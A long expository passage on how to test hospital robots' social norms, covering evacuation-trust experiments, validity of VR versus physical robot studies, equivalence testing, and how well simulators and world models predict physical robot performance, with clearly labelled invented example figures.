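They then tried other kinds of failure, and in some cases the experimenter even said that the robot was broken. Wagner and colleagues count 27 of 29 people who followed or stood by a robot that had failed, and 13 of 13 who followed one that hadn't. (Robinette's count in Bioscience Technology's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) differs by one: of the 42 people, 37 followed the robot, two waited with it and three took the marked exit.)

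Only the robot's mistakes during the emergency itself discouraged people from following it, according to the researchers' paper, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* Even then, some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

The participants who followed the robot may not have trusted it. Many didn't notice the exit sign, so they may not have realised that they had a choice. Others said that they didn't feel in immediate danger, or explained the risk away as part of the experiment. Yet 81% said that following the robot meant they trusted it. Wagner and colleagues suspect that people inferred this afterwards from what they had done. If so, the questionnaire added no independent evidence of trust to the behavioural measure.

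On screen, 24% of participants followed the robot after its detour, while 93% followed or stayed with a faulty robot in the building. The physical setting may not explain all of this difference. The on-screen study asked participants just before the alarm whether the robot had guided them well, then told them they could take any path out. Both would have encouraged them to consider alternatives. The on-screen study also recruited online workers, while the physical one included many university students.

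Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, argues that researchers should support simulated evacuations with experiments using real robots. Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues (2022) have since built an evacuation simulation for a virtual reality headset, which they describe in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*. Participants first meet a physical robot, then put on the headset and see a virtual copy of the robot in a virtual copy of the same room. During a tour of several buildings, the robot tells them that they may use any exit and has them lead the way out of one building. Later it gets lost twice, and then a simulated fire or shooting begins.

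This design shows participants that they can leave without the robot, so following it is better evidence of trust. The researchers can also measure grip strength and pupil size as signs of stress, and use eye tracking to see whether people noticed the exit signs. They planned to compare the results with physical runs. Their early findings suggest that people take the simulated shooting seriously and behave much as they did around physical robots.

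The physical study suggests that even robots never meant to guide anyone could mislead people in a hospital. If a delivery robot heads to its charger during a fire alarm, a few confused visitors might follow it.

### A test of calibrated trust

To find out whether trust is calibrated, a tester can vary how often the robot really breaks a norm and see whether users' trust varies with it. Suppose each participant lies in the virtual bed and receives 20 deliveries. The tester randomly assigns them a robot that waits for permission on 95%, 80% or 50% of visits. Afterwards, participants estimate how often the robot will wait in future. Here are some invented results:

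| True compliance | Average estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 5 points too low |
| 80% | 85% | 5 points too high |
| 50% | 75% | 25 points too high |

These estimates lie on a straight line:

estimate = 58.3 + 0.33 × true compliance (both in %)

If trust were perfectly calibrated, the line would start at 0 and have a slope of 1. Here trust moves in the right direction but only a third as far as it should. A tester who tried only the best robot would conclude that users are slightly too cautious, and would miss how badly they overrate a poor one.

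The test should also give participants a decision. Before some deliveries, they could choose between relying on the robot and having a virtual nurse watch the door, which means a longer wait. In a simple version of the risk calculation that Wagner and colleagues use, a participant should rely on the robot if

p × L < c

where p is the probability of a violation, L is how bad the violation would be, and c is the cost of having the nurse. If an intrusion is 10 times as bad as the wait, relying on the robot makes sense only when p is below 10%. Of the three robots, only the 95% one is good enough. For a milder norm, where a violation is only twice as bad as the wait, the 80% robot would do as well.

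People will disagree about how bad an intrusion is, but random assignment handles this reasonably well because each group should contain a similar mix of people. If roughly equal shares of all three groups rely on the robot, their reliance doesn't depend on how it behaves.

The test needs more participants than many studies of this kind have. The detour experiment had fewer than 60 people in each of its two main groups, which was plenty to distinguish 71% from 24%. A tester would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 80% reliance.

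A tester could then have half of the robots at each level apologise for their last mistake when they next ask to come in. If the apology changes people's reliance more than a large difference in compliance does, users are judging the robot more by its politeness than by how well it follows the norms. Another group could meet a robot that suddenly gets worse after the tenth delivery, so that the tester can count the intrusions before each person calls the nurse. This test is worth repeating with a fire alarm sounding, since people may stop checking the robot's behaviour under stress.

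Rare violations are harder to test because users can't respond to a difference they never see. Over 20 deliveries, 82% of participants would see no violation from a robot that complies 99% of the time, and 98% would see none from a robot that complies 99.9% of the time. Most patients would have the same experience of both robots, although one breaks the norm 10 times as often. The hospital would have to tell them the robot's record, and the tester would check whether this information changes what they do.

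If people rely too much on an unreliable robot, the hospital can't count on them to catch its mistakes. The Georgia Tech Research Institute reports that after the smoke experiment, Wagner suggested the more important question might now be how to prevent people from trusting such robots too much. A notice that the robot sometimes mishears a refusal might help. The same test can show whether it does, because a useful warning would reduce reliance on the 50% robot much more than on the 95% one. A warning that reduced reliance on both equally would only make patients call the nurse more often.

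## Do people treat a virtual robot as they would a physical one?

A test in virtual reality can show whether people rely on a virtual robot as much as its record warrants, but the robot's eventual users will meet a physical one. Several groups of researchers have therefore staged the same encounter with a physical robot and a virtual copy, and compared how people responded. Most of these studies are small, and some contradict each other.

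### Two ways to match reality

A simulator has absolute validity if it gives the same values as reality, and relative validity if it ranks behaviours as reality does. Here are some invented distances at which patients tell an approaching robot to stop:

| Robot's behaviour | Physical robot | Virtual robot |
|---|---|---|
| Approaches silently | 120 cm | 150 cm |
| Says hello first | 90 cm | 120 cm |

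This simulator has relative validity, because patients let the robot come closer after it greeted them in both settings. A hospital could use it to decide whether the robot should say hello. The simulator lacks absolute validity, because every distance is 30 centimetres too long. If the engineers copied the virtual distances into the robot's program, it might stop slightly too far away for Ms Jones to reach the tablets.

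Testing absolute validity takes only one behaviour, which half of the participants see from a physical robot and half from a virtual one. Testing relative validity takes at least two behaviours in each setting, so that researchers can compare the differences:

interaction = difference between the behaviours in VR − difference between them in reality

Statisticians say there is an interaction when one factor changes the effect of another. In the table, the greeting shortens the distance by 30 centimetres in both settings, so the interaction is zero. A modest interaction would make the greeting look more or less useful than it is. A large one could reverse the order of the robots, and the hospital would then choose the one that patients like less.

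Many published comparisons used only one behaviour with the physical robot, so they are poor evidence about relative validity, which a designer comparing greetings needs.

### How close is comfortable?

In *Comparing Human-Robot Proxemics between Virtual Reality and the Real World*, Li, van Almkerk and colleagues (2019) found that people preferred to be closer to a physical robot than to a virtual one. The virtual robot also made them more uncomfortable, which may explain the extra distance. The results were consistent whether the virtual room looked more or less familiar to participants, so a hospital might not need to model its ward in detail. In a thesis on the same comparison, *Comparing human-robot proxemics between virtual reality and the real world*, Li (2018) identifies the robot as Pepper and advises researchers to check how people perceive a virtual robot before using it to study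 human behaviour.

Augmented reality (AR), which adds virtual objects to a person's view of the real room, produced a similar result. Herzog, Nertinger and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Perceived Discomfort and Proxemic Behavior towards Robots*, had a humanoid service robot approach 32 people four times each. One version was physical, one was an AR copy of the same size, and two were smaller AR copies. People wanted more distance from the full-sized AR robot than from the physical one, but their discomfort ratings didn't differ.

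Herzog and colleagues conclude that results from AR and physical robots are comparable in relative terms, and that designers could use AR to compare versions of a robot before building them. People wanted more distance from the largest AR robot than from the smaller ones. But the experiment included only one size of physical robot, so it can't show whether size matters in the same way for physical robots.

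People may keep virtual robots further away because they misjudge distances. Objects in VR tend to look closer than they are. If a patient perceives virtual distances as 80% of their true length (an invented figure) and wants the robot to stay 1.2 metres away, she will stop it at 1.5 metres. The larger errors that people made when estimating distances in AR fit this explanation. If it is right, a tester could first ask each participant to judge a few known distances, then use their errors to correct the distances they prefer.

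Some of the gap may come from how researchers measure it. *An Interactive Augmented Reality Interface for Personalized Proxemics Modeling* (2024) compares people's preferred distances from a physical and a virtual Kuri, a small home robot. The virtual robot stopped almost as soon as the participant touched the screen, while the physical one took a second to stop after the participant gestured. A robot moving at 0.3 metres per second would travel another 30 centimetres in that second. A researcher who overlooked the delay would conclude that people let physical robots come closer, even if they wanted both robots to stop at the same distance.

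One small study, *Toward Virtual Reality-based Evaluation of Robot Navigation among People* (Grzeskowiak, Babel and colleagues, 2020), found a difference in the opposite direction. Each participant tried to stay 1.5 metres in front of a Pepper robot as it rolled slowly back and forth. In the virtual version, participants saw a copy of a physical Pepper that was moving in the other half of the room. On average, they stayed 1.39 metres from the physical robot but only 1.03 metres from the virtual one. The researchers suggest that people may be less afraid of a collision in VR.

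Only five participants provided usable data, and they had instructions to keep a set distance rather than a comfortable one. The virtual robot also moved too fast because of errors in the physical robot's motion sensors, and some participants timed their steps by the sound of the physical robot. Although the participants' distance-keeping didn't transfer well to VR, the robot's did. When they swapped roles, the robot stayed 1.73 metres from the participant in reality and 1.74 metres away in VR.

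Research on virtual people offers better evidence of relative validity. *The Impact of Navigation on Proxemics in an Immersive Virtual Environment* (2025) reports that the factors that affect how far apart people stand in reality generally have similar effects in VR. For example, people stand closer together in larger rooms in both settings. They also tend to stand further apart in VR than in reality, as they did from the virtual robots of Li and Herzog. According to the paper, teleporting, a common way of moving around in VR, may also affect distance. A hospital that tests norms about distance should therefore give participants enough space to walk instead of teleporting.

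### Reading a robot's gestures

*Virtual-reality as a Simulation Tool for Non-humanoid Social Robots* (Sadka, Zuckerman and colleagues, 2020) used a robot consisting of a small ball that rolls over a dome. It has no face, arms or voice, so people can interpret it only by its movement. They tend to see a greeting when the ball rolls towards them from the back of the dome, and to think it is avoiding them when it rolls away and disappears behind the dome.

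The researchers randomly assigned 38 students to meet either the physical robot or a virtual copy. Both groups walked into a room, followed a partition to three blue dots on the floor, and turned to face the robot, which then made a gesture. The virtual room matched the physical one, and the VR group could touch a real partition where they saw the virtual one. Each student saw two approaching and two avoiding gestures and rated each encounter.

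Both groups found the approaching gestures far more welcoming than the avoiding ones. This result supports the simulator's relative validity, which the experiment could test properly because it used both kinds of gesture in both settings.

Sadka and colleagues also looked for signs that the gestures had a stronger effect in one setting than in the other. They calculated a Bayes factor for each of four measures, which is how many times more probable the results are if there is such an interaction than if there isn't. They considered a factor of 3 compelling evidence of an interaction, and none came close. But a convincing case against an interaction would need a factor of about 1/3 or less by the same standard:

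| Measure | Bayes factor | Evidence against an interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Negative encounter (e.g. ignoring) | 0.27 | 3.7 to 1 |
| Positive encounter (e.g. greeting) | 0.35 | 2.9 to 1 |
| Animacy (how alive the robot seems) | 0.55 | 1.8 to 1 |
| Likeability | 0.69 | 1.4 to 1 |

Only the first measure clearly meets this standard. The students agreed about which gesture was friendlier, but the results are weak evidence that the gesture had the same effect on how much they liked the robot in both settings.

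Approaching and avoiding are also easy to tell apart. A robot at Ms Jones's door is more likely to differ from its rival in the length of a pause or the angle of its head, and VR could preserve the obvious contrast while losing these subtler ones. (Readers who follow up this study should know that its summary of earlier research reverses the result of Li and colleagues, reporting that people wanted more space from the physical robot.)

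### Keeping a robot's secret

Psychologists have tested whether people apply the norm of keeping secrets to a robot. In Peter Kahn, Kanda and colleagues' *Will People Keep the Secret of a Humanoid Robot?* (2015), 81 adults spent 20 minutes with a guide who showed them around a laboratory. The guide was a person, a physical robot called Robovie that behaved very sociably, or the same robot with only basic social behaviour. The guide confided a failing and asked the participant to keep it secret. An experimenter later asked the participant about it directly.

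Sixty-seven percent of participants kept the person's secret, 59% kept the sociable robot's and 11% kept the rudimentary robot's. The difference between the person and the sociable robot could be due to chance, but participants were clearly less likely to keep the rudimentary robot's secret.

Wijnen, Lemaignan and Bremner (2020), in *Towards using Virtual Reality for Replicating HRI Studies*, repeated the physical experiment in VR and found many differences in how participants saw the guides. According to Yu, Hoggenmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Feel the Presence*, participants in the VR version were more likely to keep the secret of the less social robot. A designer who relied on the VR version would therefore have made the robot less sociable so that people would keep its secret, although the physical experiment suggested the opposite.

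This looks like a failure of relative validity, but VR may not be the cause. The researchers had to change parts of the original experiment, and they compared their participants with people another group had tested years before. They decided that they couldn't conclude from the results whether VR is suitable for such studies. In the original, the robot was in the room when the experimenter asked about its secret. If a VR participant takes off the headset before answering, the robot is no longer there to hear. A fair comparison would randomly assign people to physical and virtual guides in the same month, with the same script and the same person asking the question.

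### What "no difference" means for trust

Plomin, Schweidler and Oehme (2023), in *Virtual reality check*, randomly assigned 30 people aged 19 to 78 to one of three versions of a tour of five paintings in a small gallery. The guide was Temi, a wheeled robot with a touchscreen and no arms. Ten people met the physical robot, ten met a virtual copy through a headset, and ten used a gamepad to follow the virtual copy on an ordinary screen. At each painting, visitors could ask Temi for more information or move on.

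Average trust on Schaefer's questionnaire was 83.9% for the physical robot, 78.8% in VR and 81.7% on screen. These differences weren't statistically significant. *Virtual Reality Check*, a page by Fraunhofer FOKUS, the German institute where Plomin works, reports that the setting had "no significant impact" on trust, which a hospital manager could easily misread as "no impact".

With ten people in each group, the study had little chance of finding an effect. Plomin and colleagues report 15.5% power for the trust score, which is the chance that a study of this size would detect true differences as large as those they observed. The averages and their spread imply a 95% confidence interval of about −5 to +15 points for the difference in trust score (physical minus virtual), so people might trust the physical robot slightly less than the virtual one or a good deal more. Responses were also poorly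 consistent across the questionnaire's items, so the researchers set the score aside when they discussed their results.

Plomin and colleagues also measured how far people stayed from the robot, as a sign of trust. On the way to the first painting, visitors followed the physical robot at an average of 0.74 metres, the virtual one at 0.98 metres and the one on the screen at 1.98 metres. The researchers expected no difference between the physical and virtual robots, so they set the significance threshold for that comparison at .20 instead of the usual .05 to make a difference easier to detect. The result was p = .057, so the difference was significant by their own standard. They acknowledge this early difference in one passage of their discussion, but in another they treat the lack of any difference at the .20 level as a clear indication that the two settings give very similar results.

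The people using a screen had practical reasons for standing farther back. Two said they couldn't otherwise see the robot and the painting at once, and six of the ten had never used a gamepad. By the fifth painting, the average distances in all three settings were within about 12 centimetres of each other. Practice probably explains some of the convergence, but people may also have stood wherever the paintings looked best, regardless of the robot. The researchers suggest repeating the tour without the robot to test this.

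### Testing for equivalence

In an ordinary significance test, researchers assume there is no difference and look for evidence against that assumption. A small study usually fails to find such evidence, so researchers who hope to find no difference are more likely to get that result if they recruit too few people. In an equivalence test, they instead assume the difference is large enough to matter and need evidence that it isn't.

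The researcher first chooses a margin, Δ, which is the smallest difference that would matter in practice. Two tests follow. One checks whether the true difference is above −Δ, and the other whether it is below +Δ. Both succeed, at the usual 5% level, when the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the two limits:

−Δ < difference ± t × SE < +Δ

SE is the standard error, which measures how precisely the study has estimated the difference, and t is about 1.73 for two groups of ten. Applying this to the distances that Plomin and colleagues report gives roughly these intervals:

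| Where | Physical minus VR | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Walking to the first painting | −24 cm | −41 to −7 cm |
| Painting 1 | −11 cm | −23 to +1 cm |
| Painting 2 | +8 cm | −4 to +20 cm |
| Painting 3 | −6 cm | −16 to +4 cm |
| Painting 4 | −5 cm | −15 to +5 cm |
| Painting 5 | −1 cm | −17 to +15 cm |

If a hospital could tolerate an error of 20 centimetres, the study would show VR to be accurate enough at the last three paintings but not on the walk to the first one. With a limit of 10 centimetres, it would not show this anywhere. Even at the fifth painting, where the average difference was 1 centimetre and the ordinary test found no sign of a difference (p = .992), the interval still includes a difference of 15 centimetres.

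Researchers have to choose the margin before they see the results, because afterwards they could pick whichever one their data satisfy. The right margin depends on the norm. An error of 20 centimetres hardly matters when a robot is following someone down a corridor, but it matters a lot when a robot is reaching towards a patient's face.

Demonstrating equivalence takes many participants. For an 80% chance of success when there is truly no difference, each group needs about

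n = 17 × (SD / Δ)²

people, where SD is the standard deviation, or how much people vary within a group. The trust scores in the gallery had an SD of roughly 10.7 points. With a margin of 5 points, each group would need about 78 people instead of ten. Having everyone meet both robots, as Herzog and colleagues did, reduces the number because each person serves as their own comparison, though the researchers then have to vary which robot comes first.

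### The same score by different tactics

Two groups can have matching average scores even when they behave differently. In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (Dallas, Getachew and colleagues, 2026), 28 people guarded computer servers in two university buildings, with a patrolling robot in each server room. The robots sent an alert when they spotted a hacker at a server. Participants had to arrive in time to interrupt the hacker while also keeping the servers from overheating. Half of them worked in the real buildings and half in a virtual copy on an ordinary screen, so the study didn't test headsets.

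Neither trust in the robots nor performance differed significantly between the groups, though with only 14 people in each, the study could have missed a real difference. People in the buildings mostly stayed in a monitoring room and watched the robots' cameras, while those on screen more often patrolled, trying to reach the next hacker before the alert came.

People in the buildings called the robots "glorified security cameras" and "pagers", while people at a screen more often described them as assistants or teammates and were more willing to trust them with sensitive information. These findings come from interviews and from what participants said while they worked. The researchers who sorted the comments knew which group each person was in, which could have influenced their sorting.

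Walking takes effort in a building but not on a screen, which may explain the difference in tactics. Participants in the buildings rated the last round as more physically demanding and less mentally demanding than the on-screen participants did. The on-screen characters walked at each participant's own measured speed, but several people complained that this felt terribly slow.

The same thing could happen in a test with nurses. Nurses at a screen can check on every delivery by pressing a key, but at the end of a real shift they may glance at an alert and assume all is well. They might give the robot the same trust score in both settings, but the simulation would greatly overestimate how many of the robot's mistakes they would catch in practice.

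Dallas and colleagues also asked participants how present they felt. People in the buildings didn't report significantly more presence than people looking at a picture of them on a monitor. Being in a building surely feels different from looking at a monitor, so either the questionnaire or the sample was too weak to detect the difference. A high presence score is therefore poor evidence that people will behave naturally in a simulator.

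Workload has differed between settings in other studies too. Dallas and colleagues count among these a 2024 study by Tsoi and colleagues, which compared how simulation and interactivity affect people's perceptions of a robot during navigation tasks. Workload matters when testing norms because people concentrating on the controls have less attention for the robot's behavior. A participant who doesn't complain that the virtual robot cut in front of them may have been looking for the right button and not noticed.

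### When people can touch the robot

Research on touch often relies on pictures or videos, as Wang and colleagues note, and leaves participants to imagine how the touch would feel.

Yu and colleagues tested whether adding touch to VR changes people's responses. In their virtual street, a robot needed a pedestrian to move out of its way, press the button at a traffic light, or free it when it was stuck. It asked for help by speaking, showing a sad face, or projecting a game onto the ground. Twenty-four people had taken part in an earlier study with ordinary controllers. Twelve new participants wore gloves that press on the skin and resist finger movement, powered by a compressor in a 9-kilogram backpack.

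People helped in 96.3% of trials with gloves and 96.8% with controllers. Because they helped in nearly every trial, there was little room for a difference between the two to appear.

On seven-point scales, people with gloves did rate the robot 0.8 points higher for liking and 1.0 point higher for affective trust (emotional trust, as opposed to confidence in its ability) than people with controllers. They also made more physical contact with it. Some tapped the robot, dragged it by its flagpole or nudged it with a foot, one gave it a high five, and one kicked it when it didn't respond. The only comparable act in the controller group was a tap. Two people in that group had thought of using their feet but weren't sure they were allowed to.

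Both groups were in VR, so the study can't show which group behaved more like pedestrians around a physical robot. But since the groups liked the robot to different degrees, at most one of the two setups can have absolute validity for liking. The gloves added touch but also left people's hands free, which several participants gave as the reason for their livelier behaviour.

Yu and colleagues did not find that the gloves significantly changed how the three ways of asking for help compared. They conclude that VR is a robust tool for comparing designs even without touch. They may be right, but the study had only 36 participants and no equivalence test, and it compared one kind of VR with another.

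A robot arm that helps people assemble things is a harder case, because the person and the robot have to coordinate their movements. In *Lessons From A Small-Scale Robot Joining Experiment in VR*, Higgins, Barron and colleagues (2023) asked 11 people to build a simple electrical circuit from wires, a small light and conductive putty while a robot held the light. Six worked with a physical arm and five with a virtual one, and the same program controlled both.

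Both groups needed an average of 2.6 attempts, but people in VR took 477 seconds, compared with 206 for people with the physical arm. The times varied too much within each group for the exact ratio to mean much. Still, a slowdown like this would spoil a test of how long a robot should wait for a patient. If virtual patients take twice as long to find the cup, a robot that learns from them how long to wait will keep its arm out long after Ms Jones has taken the cup.

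Comfort ratings didn't differ significantly between the virtual and physical robots, but with groups of five and six, that result is almost uninformative. One participant's experience is more useful. The physical arm moved unexpectedly towards them, and they worried that it would poke them with the light's wires. The virtual arm moved more smoothly, partly because its simulated camera was free of noise. So people may respond differently to a physical robot because it behaves differently, even if the headset has no effect on them.

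### Who has taken part?

Helgert, Straßmann and Eimler (2026), in *A Decade of Human–Robot Interaction Through Immersive Lenses*, searched for studies that used VR or AR to investigate how people respond to social robots. Of 6,527 records published between 2015 and April 2025, only 33 met their criteria. In 15 of these studies, participants didn't interact with the robot, and in 12, a hidden person controlled it. Most therefore can't show how people respond to a virtual robot that acts on its own and answers them.

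The participants were also unlike hospital patients. The studies that recorded sex included 490 men and 335 women. At least 616 participants were university students and only 42 were older adults. Helgert and colleagues describe the participants and the researchers as mostly Western, young and male. Seven studies concerned healthcare and one a medical facility.

This leaves a gap that more studies of students can't fill. A student may treat a virtual and a physical robot alike because both are interesting gadgets. An 80-year-old who has never worn a headset might be calm around a physical robot but disoriented by a virtual one, or might not take the virtual one seriously. Eight of the 33 studies listed checking simulated results against reality as future work. For a hospital, the most useful check would be one with participants similar to its patients in age and health.

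### Which norms can a virtual robot test?

The evidence so far supports different conclusions for different kinds of norm:

| Kind of norm | Relative validity | Absolute validity |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a proper distance | Likely, judging mainly by studies of virtual people | Poor, and the error can go either way |
| Showing welcome or avoidance by gesture | Good for an obvious contrast | No difference found, in one small study |
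| Keeping a confidence | Doubtful, since the one replication gave a different pattern | Doubtful for the same reason |
| Giving people enough time | Unknown | Poor for tasks that involve handling objects |
| Touching people acceptably | Unknown | Doubtful, since equipment changes how much people like the robot |
| Announcing itself before entering | Unknown | Unknown |

Using VR to set a norm with a number in it, such as how close to stop or how long to wait, requires absolute validity. A hospital should therefore use VR to narrow the range and then measure the final value with a physical robot. If virtual patients prefer 1.5 metres to both 1 metre and 2 metres, engineers have a sensible starting point for physical tests, but they shouldn't program that distance into the robot without those tests.

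Many other norms come down to a choice between two behaviours, and for these relative validity is enough. The norm in the last row of the table, that a robot should announce itself, is the one a delivery robot will need most often, but none of the comparisons above had a robot enter somebody's room.

Researchers have come closer to testing this with humans than with robots. *Effect of Social Settings on Proxemics During Social Interactions* describes an experiment in which people experienced a breach of distance norms at a train station and in a sports fan zone, in both real and virtual conditions. A hospital could adapt this design for its robot, but would need four groups of patients, one for each combination of a physical or virtual robot that either announces itself or enters silently.

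The number of patients needed depends on what the hospital wants to show. Suppose the robot's average rating rises by one point on a seven-point scale when it announces itself, and ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 points (both figures are invented). With about 24 patients in each group, or just under 100 in all, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit in each setting. Showing that the benefit is the same size in both settings, to within half a point, would require nearly 800 patients.

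The smaller study would be enough to choose a greeting. If patients preferred the announcement in both settings, the hospital could test other greetings in the simulator with more confidence. If they preferred it only from the virtual robot and wanted the physical one to come in quietly, the hospital would learn this before programming the wrong norm into every robot on the ward.

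## What must follow the simulator before a robot is deployed?

Malle and colleagues write that deployment of the physical robot "can safely proceed" once the robot has passed its evaluations. But a good score in a simulator is weak evidence until someone has compared that simulator with a physical robot, and even an accurate simulator can test a robot against the wrong norms.

### Comparing simulated and physical scores

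To check the simulator, engineers can pick some of its scenes at random, build them in a spare room with a bed and a door, and run the physical robot through them. Here are invented results for five versions of a robot:

| Version | Visits without a violation, simulated | Visits without a violation, physical |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% |
| B | 60% | 52% |
| C | 75% | 61% |
| D | 88% | 78% |
| E | 92% | 74% |

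The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line, is 0.98 out of a possible 1. The Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the versions, is 0.90 because the simulator ranks D and E in the wrong order.

Some swaps matter more than others. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, describes a measure called rank violation, which weights each wrongly ordered pair by the difference between their physical scores. In the usual version, the tester finds the worst such error for each robot and averages them:

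rank violation = (1/n) × Σ_i max_j |R_i − R_j|, counting only pairs in the wrong order

R is the physical score and n is the number of robots. D and E differ by 4 percentage points, so the result is (0.04 + 0.04) / 5 = 0.016, where 0 is perfect.

Although all three figures look excellent, a hospital that relied on this simulator would choose E, which isn't the best version, and would expect it to break norms on 8% of visits when the true figure is 26%. An error that affects every version equally doesn't change a correlation. Correlations also tend to be higher when the comparison includes very poor versions, which almost any simulator would rank below good ones, but a hospital is more likely to be choosing between D and E.

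### How well do simulators predict physical results?

Several recent studies of robot arms report correlations as high as those in the table. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compares a simulator with 752 physical trials of picking up objects and reports a Pearson correlation of 0.96 and a Spearman correlation of 0.98. Its results for opening and closing things are also positive, but less certain because they come from fewer physical trials. *H2RBench* (2026) reports correlations of 0.971 and 0.940 for four training methods on four tasks.

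Some researchers now replace the physics engine with a world model, a program trained on video to predict what the robot's cameras will show after each movement. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) adapted Google's video generator Veo 2 to a two-armed robot. Their world model takes the current pictures from four cameras and the movements the robot's program has chosen, and generates the next pictures. The program uses these to choose its next movements, and the cycle continues for eight seconds.

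The researchers compared the predictions with more than 1,600 physical trials. The world model ranked eight versions of the robot's program accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low. Underestimating success is probably better than overestimating it, since it would delay a good robot rather than release a bad one. The researchers also changed the scenes for one version, for example by adding soft toys or asking for an unfamiliar object. Across these changes, predicted and physical success rates had a correlation of 0.86 and a rank violation of 0.06.

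The world model also exposed dangerous behaviour. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the virtual robot touched a person's hand, and the physical robot did the same in a scene the researchers staged with props. But objects sometimes appeared from nowhere in the videos, and eight seconds may be too short for Ms Jones to wake up and answer the robot.

*RoboWorld* (2026) reports even closer agreement for a world model, with correlations of 0.989 (Pearson) and 0.970 (Spearman) for eight programs. The agreement improved as the number of trials grew. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.983 for six programs, with a rank violation of 0.002. That test was easier because the world model received each program's sequence of actions in advance. In *RoboWorld*, the program had to react to the generated pictures, so an error in a picture could lead to a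 wrong movement.

Other results are much worse. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) ranked nine programs in a simulator and on physical robots, and found Spearman correlations of only 0.18 to 0.58 between the two rankings. Performance fell most on tasks that need precise alignment or complex contact, such as hanging up mugs. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes the evidence on handling objects as mixed, whereas simulators have predicted physical results better for robots that navigate by camera. A hospital may therefore be able to rely on its simulator more for testing how the robot drives than for testing how it hands over a cup, and should check the two separately.

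Good agreement may not last, either. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar programs may misrank a program that encounters new situations or exploits a flaw in the simulator. Engineers who train a robot in the same simulator they later use to test it give it many chances to find such flaws.

### The right score for the wrong reasons

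A simulator can predict how often a robot fails without predicting how it fails. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) includes a robot's "risk profile" among the things a world model should reproduce. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested seven world models on something close to this. The figures here use a conventional simulator as the reference. The best world model's success rates correlated with the reference at 0.597, but the stage of the task at which each program failed correlated at only 0.052. Chance variation doesn't explain this, because two sets of runs in the reference simulator correlated at 0.942 and 0.903 on these two measures.

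The world models also missed sudden failures. In one task, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut a program's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of 20 percentage points. Of all such comparisons, 95.2% understated the effect of the change. With a similar error in a ward simulation, engineers could miss that a robot waits at an open door but barges through a half-open one. If the simulator also showed the violations in the wrong place, they might spend a month improving how the robot greets people when the violations happen in the corridor.

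These studies measured whether robots completed tasks, not whether they were polite, so a hospital would have to measure agreement on norms itself. It would also need to check the scoring. *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (2026) replaced the robot's path in a simulator with the paths of people who had filmed themselves walking through streets. Only 72% of these paths passed the simulator's own collision test. The walkers presumably hadn't bumped into things that often, so the reconstructed scenes or the definition of a collision were probably at fault. A hospital could run the same check with the paths a nurse takes on deliveries. If the nurse's paths fail, the test needs fixing before it is used to judge the robot.

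### Correcting the simulator's error

Once engineers have physical results for some of the simulated scenes, they can use the difference to correct the rest. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with a method whose basic form is

estimate = average simulated score + average of (physical score − simulated score) in the paired scenes

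Suppose a robot complies on 92% of 10,000 simulated visits. Engineers then pick 100 of those scenes at random and repeat them physically in a spare room. The robot complies in 91 of the 100 scenes in the simulator but only 78 in the room, a difference of 13 percentage points. The corrected estimate for all the visits is therefore 92 − 13 = 79%.

How much the simulator adds depends on how often its results match the physical results in individual scenes. If they differ in 17 of the 100 scenes, the margin of error is about 7.7 percentage points, compared with 8.1 for the physical visits alone, so the 10,000 simulated visits add almost nothing. If they differ in five scenes, the margin shrinks to about 4 points. Badithela and colleagues saved 20–25% of their physical trials this way, but in one case the gap between simulated and physical results was so large that simulation gave no benefit.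 On this evidence, a simulator can reduce the amount of physical testing, but most of it is still needed.

### Objections to the norms themselves

Coggins and Steinert's 2023 paper argues that a robot that follows norms perfectly may still behave badly. In one example, a receptionist robot in western Europe politely asks visitors to uncover their faces. Some Muslim women have good reason to object, but the people who chose the robot's norms had not thought of them. Malle and colleagues can reply that their teachers come from the community where the robot will work. This helps if the sample includes such women, though the other teachers may still outvote them. When people disagree strongly about a norm, the hospital could have the robot ask each patient instead of applying one rule to everyone.

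Coggins and Steinert also object to paternalism. A robot that ignores any command containing a swear word forces its users to avoid swearing, although it harms nobody. The Brown method can largely avoid this problem because its norms govern the robot's own actions. Ms Jones may expect the robot to be polite without wanting it to correct her.

Pluralistic ignorance is a harder problem for the method. It occurs when many members of a group privately dislike a norm but each believes that the others support it. Coggins and Steinert cite a study by Prentice and Miller in which students wrongly thought they were unusual in disliking heavy drinking. Similarly, night nurses might all teach a robot to wake patients at six because each thinks the others insist on it. Researchers could ask every nurse privately whether she would mind if the robot let patients sleep, and how many of her colleagues she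 thinks would. If 20% would mind but the average guess is 80%, the norm depends on a misunderstanding. Coggins and Steinert suggest focus groups, but nurses who don't voice their objections on the ward may not voice them in a focus group either.

People can keep following a norm out of habit even after they have openly rejected it. Staff who believe in equality may still pay less attention to instructions from female managers. A robot that copied them would do the same, but people teaching the robot may notice the contradiction if they have to say what it should do.

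Norms also go out of date, sometimes within weeks, as shaking hands did in the pandemic. Malle and colleagues already plan to keep updating the robot's norms, but Coggins and Steinert argue that a robot can't easily tell a lapse from the start of a new norm, so it may change too late or too soon. It could ask its teachers, though they may not know yet. Every update also produces an untested robot, so the simulator remains useful after deployment. Engineers can run the updated robot through all its old scenes overnight before it goes back to the ward.

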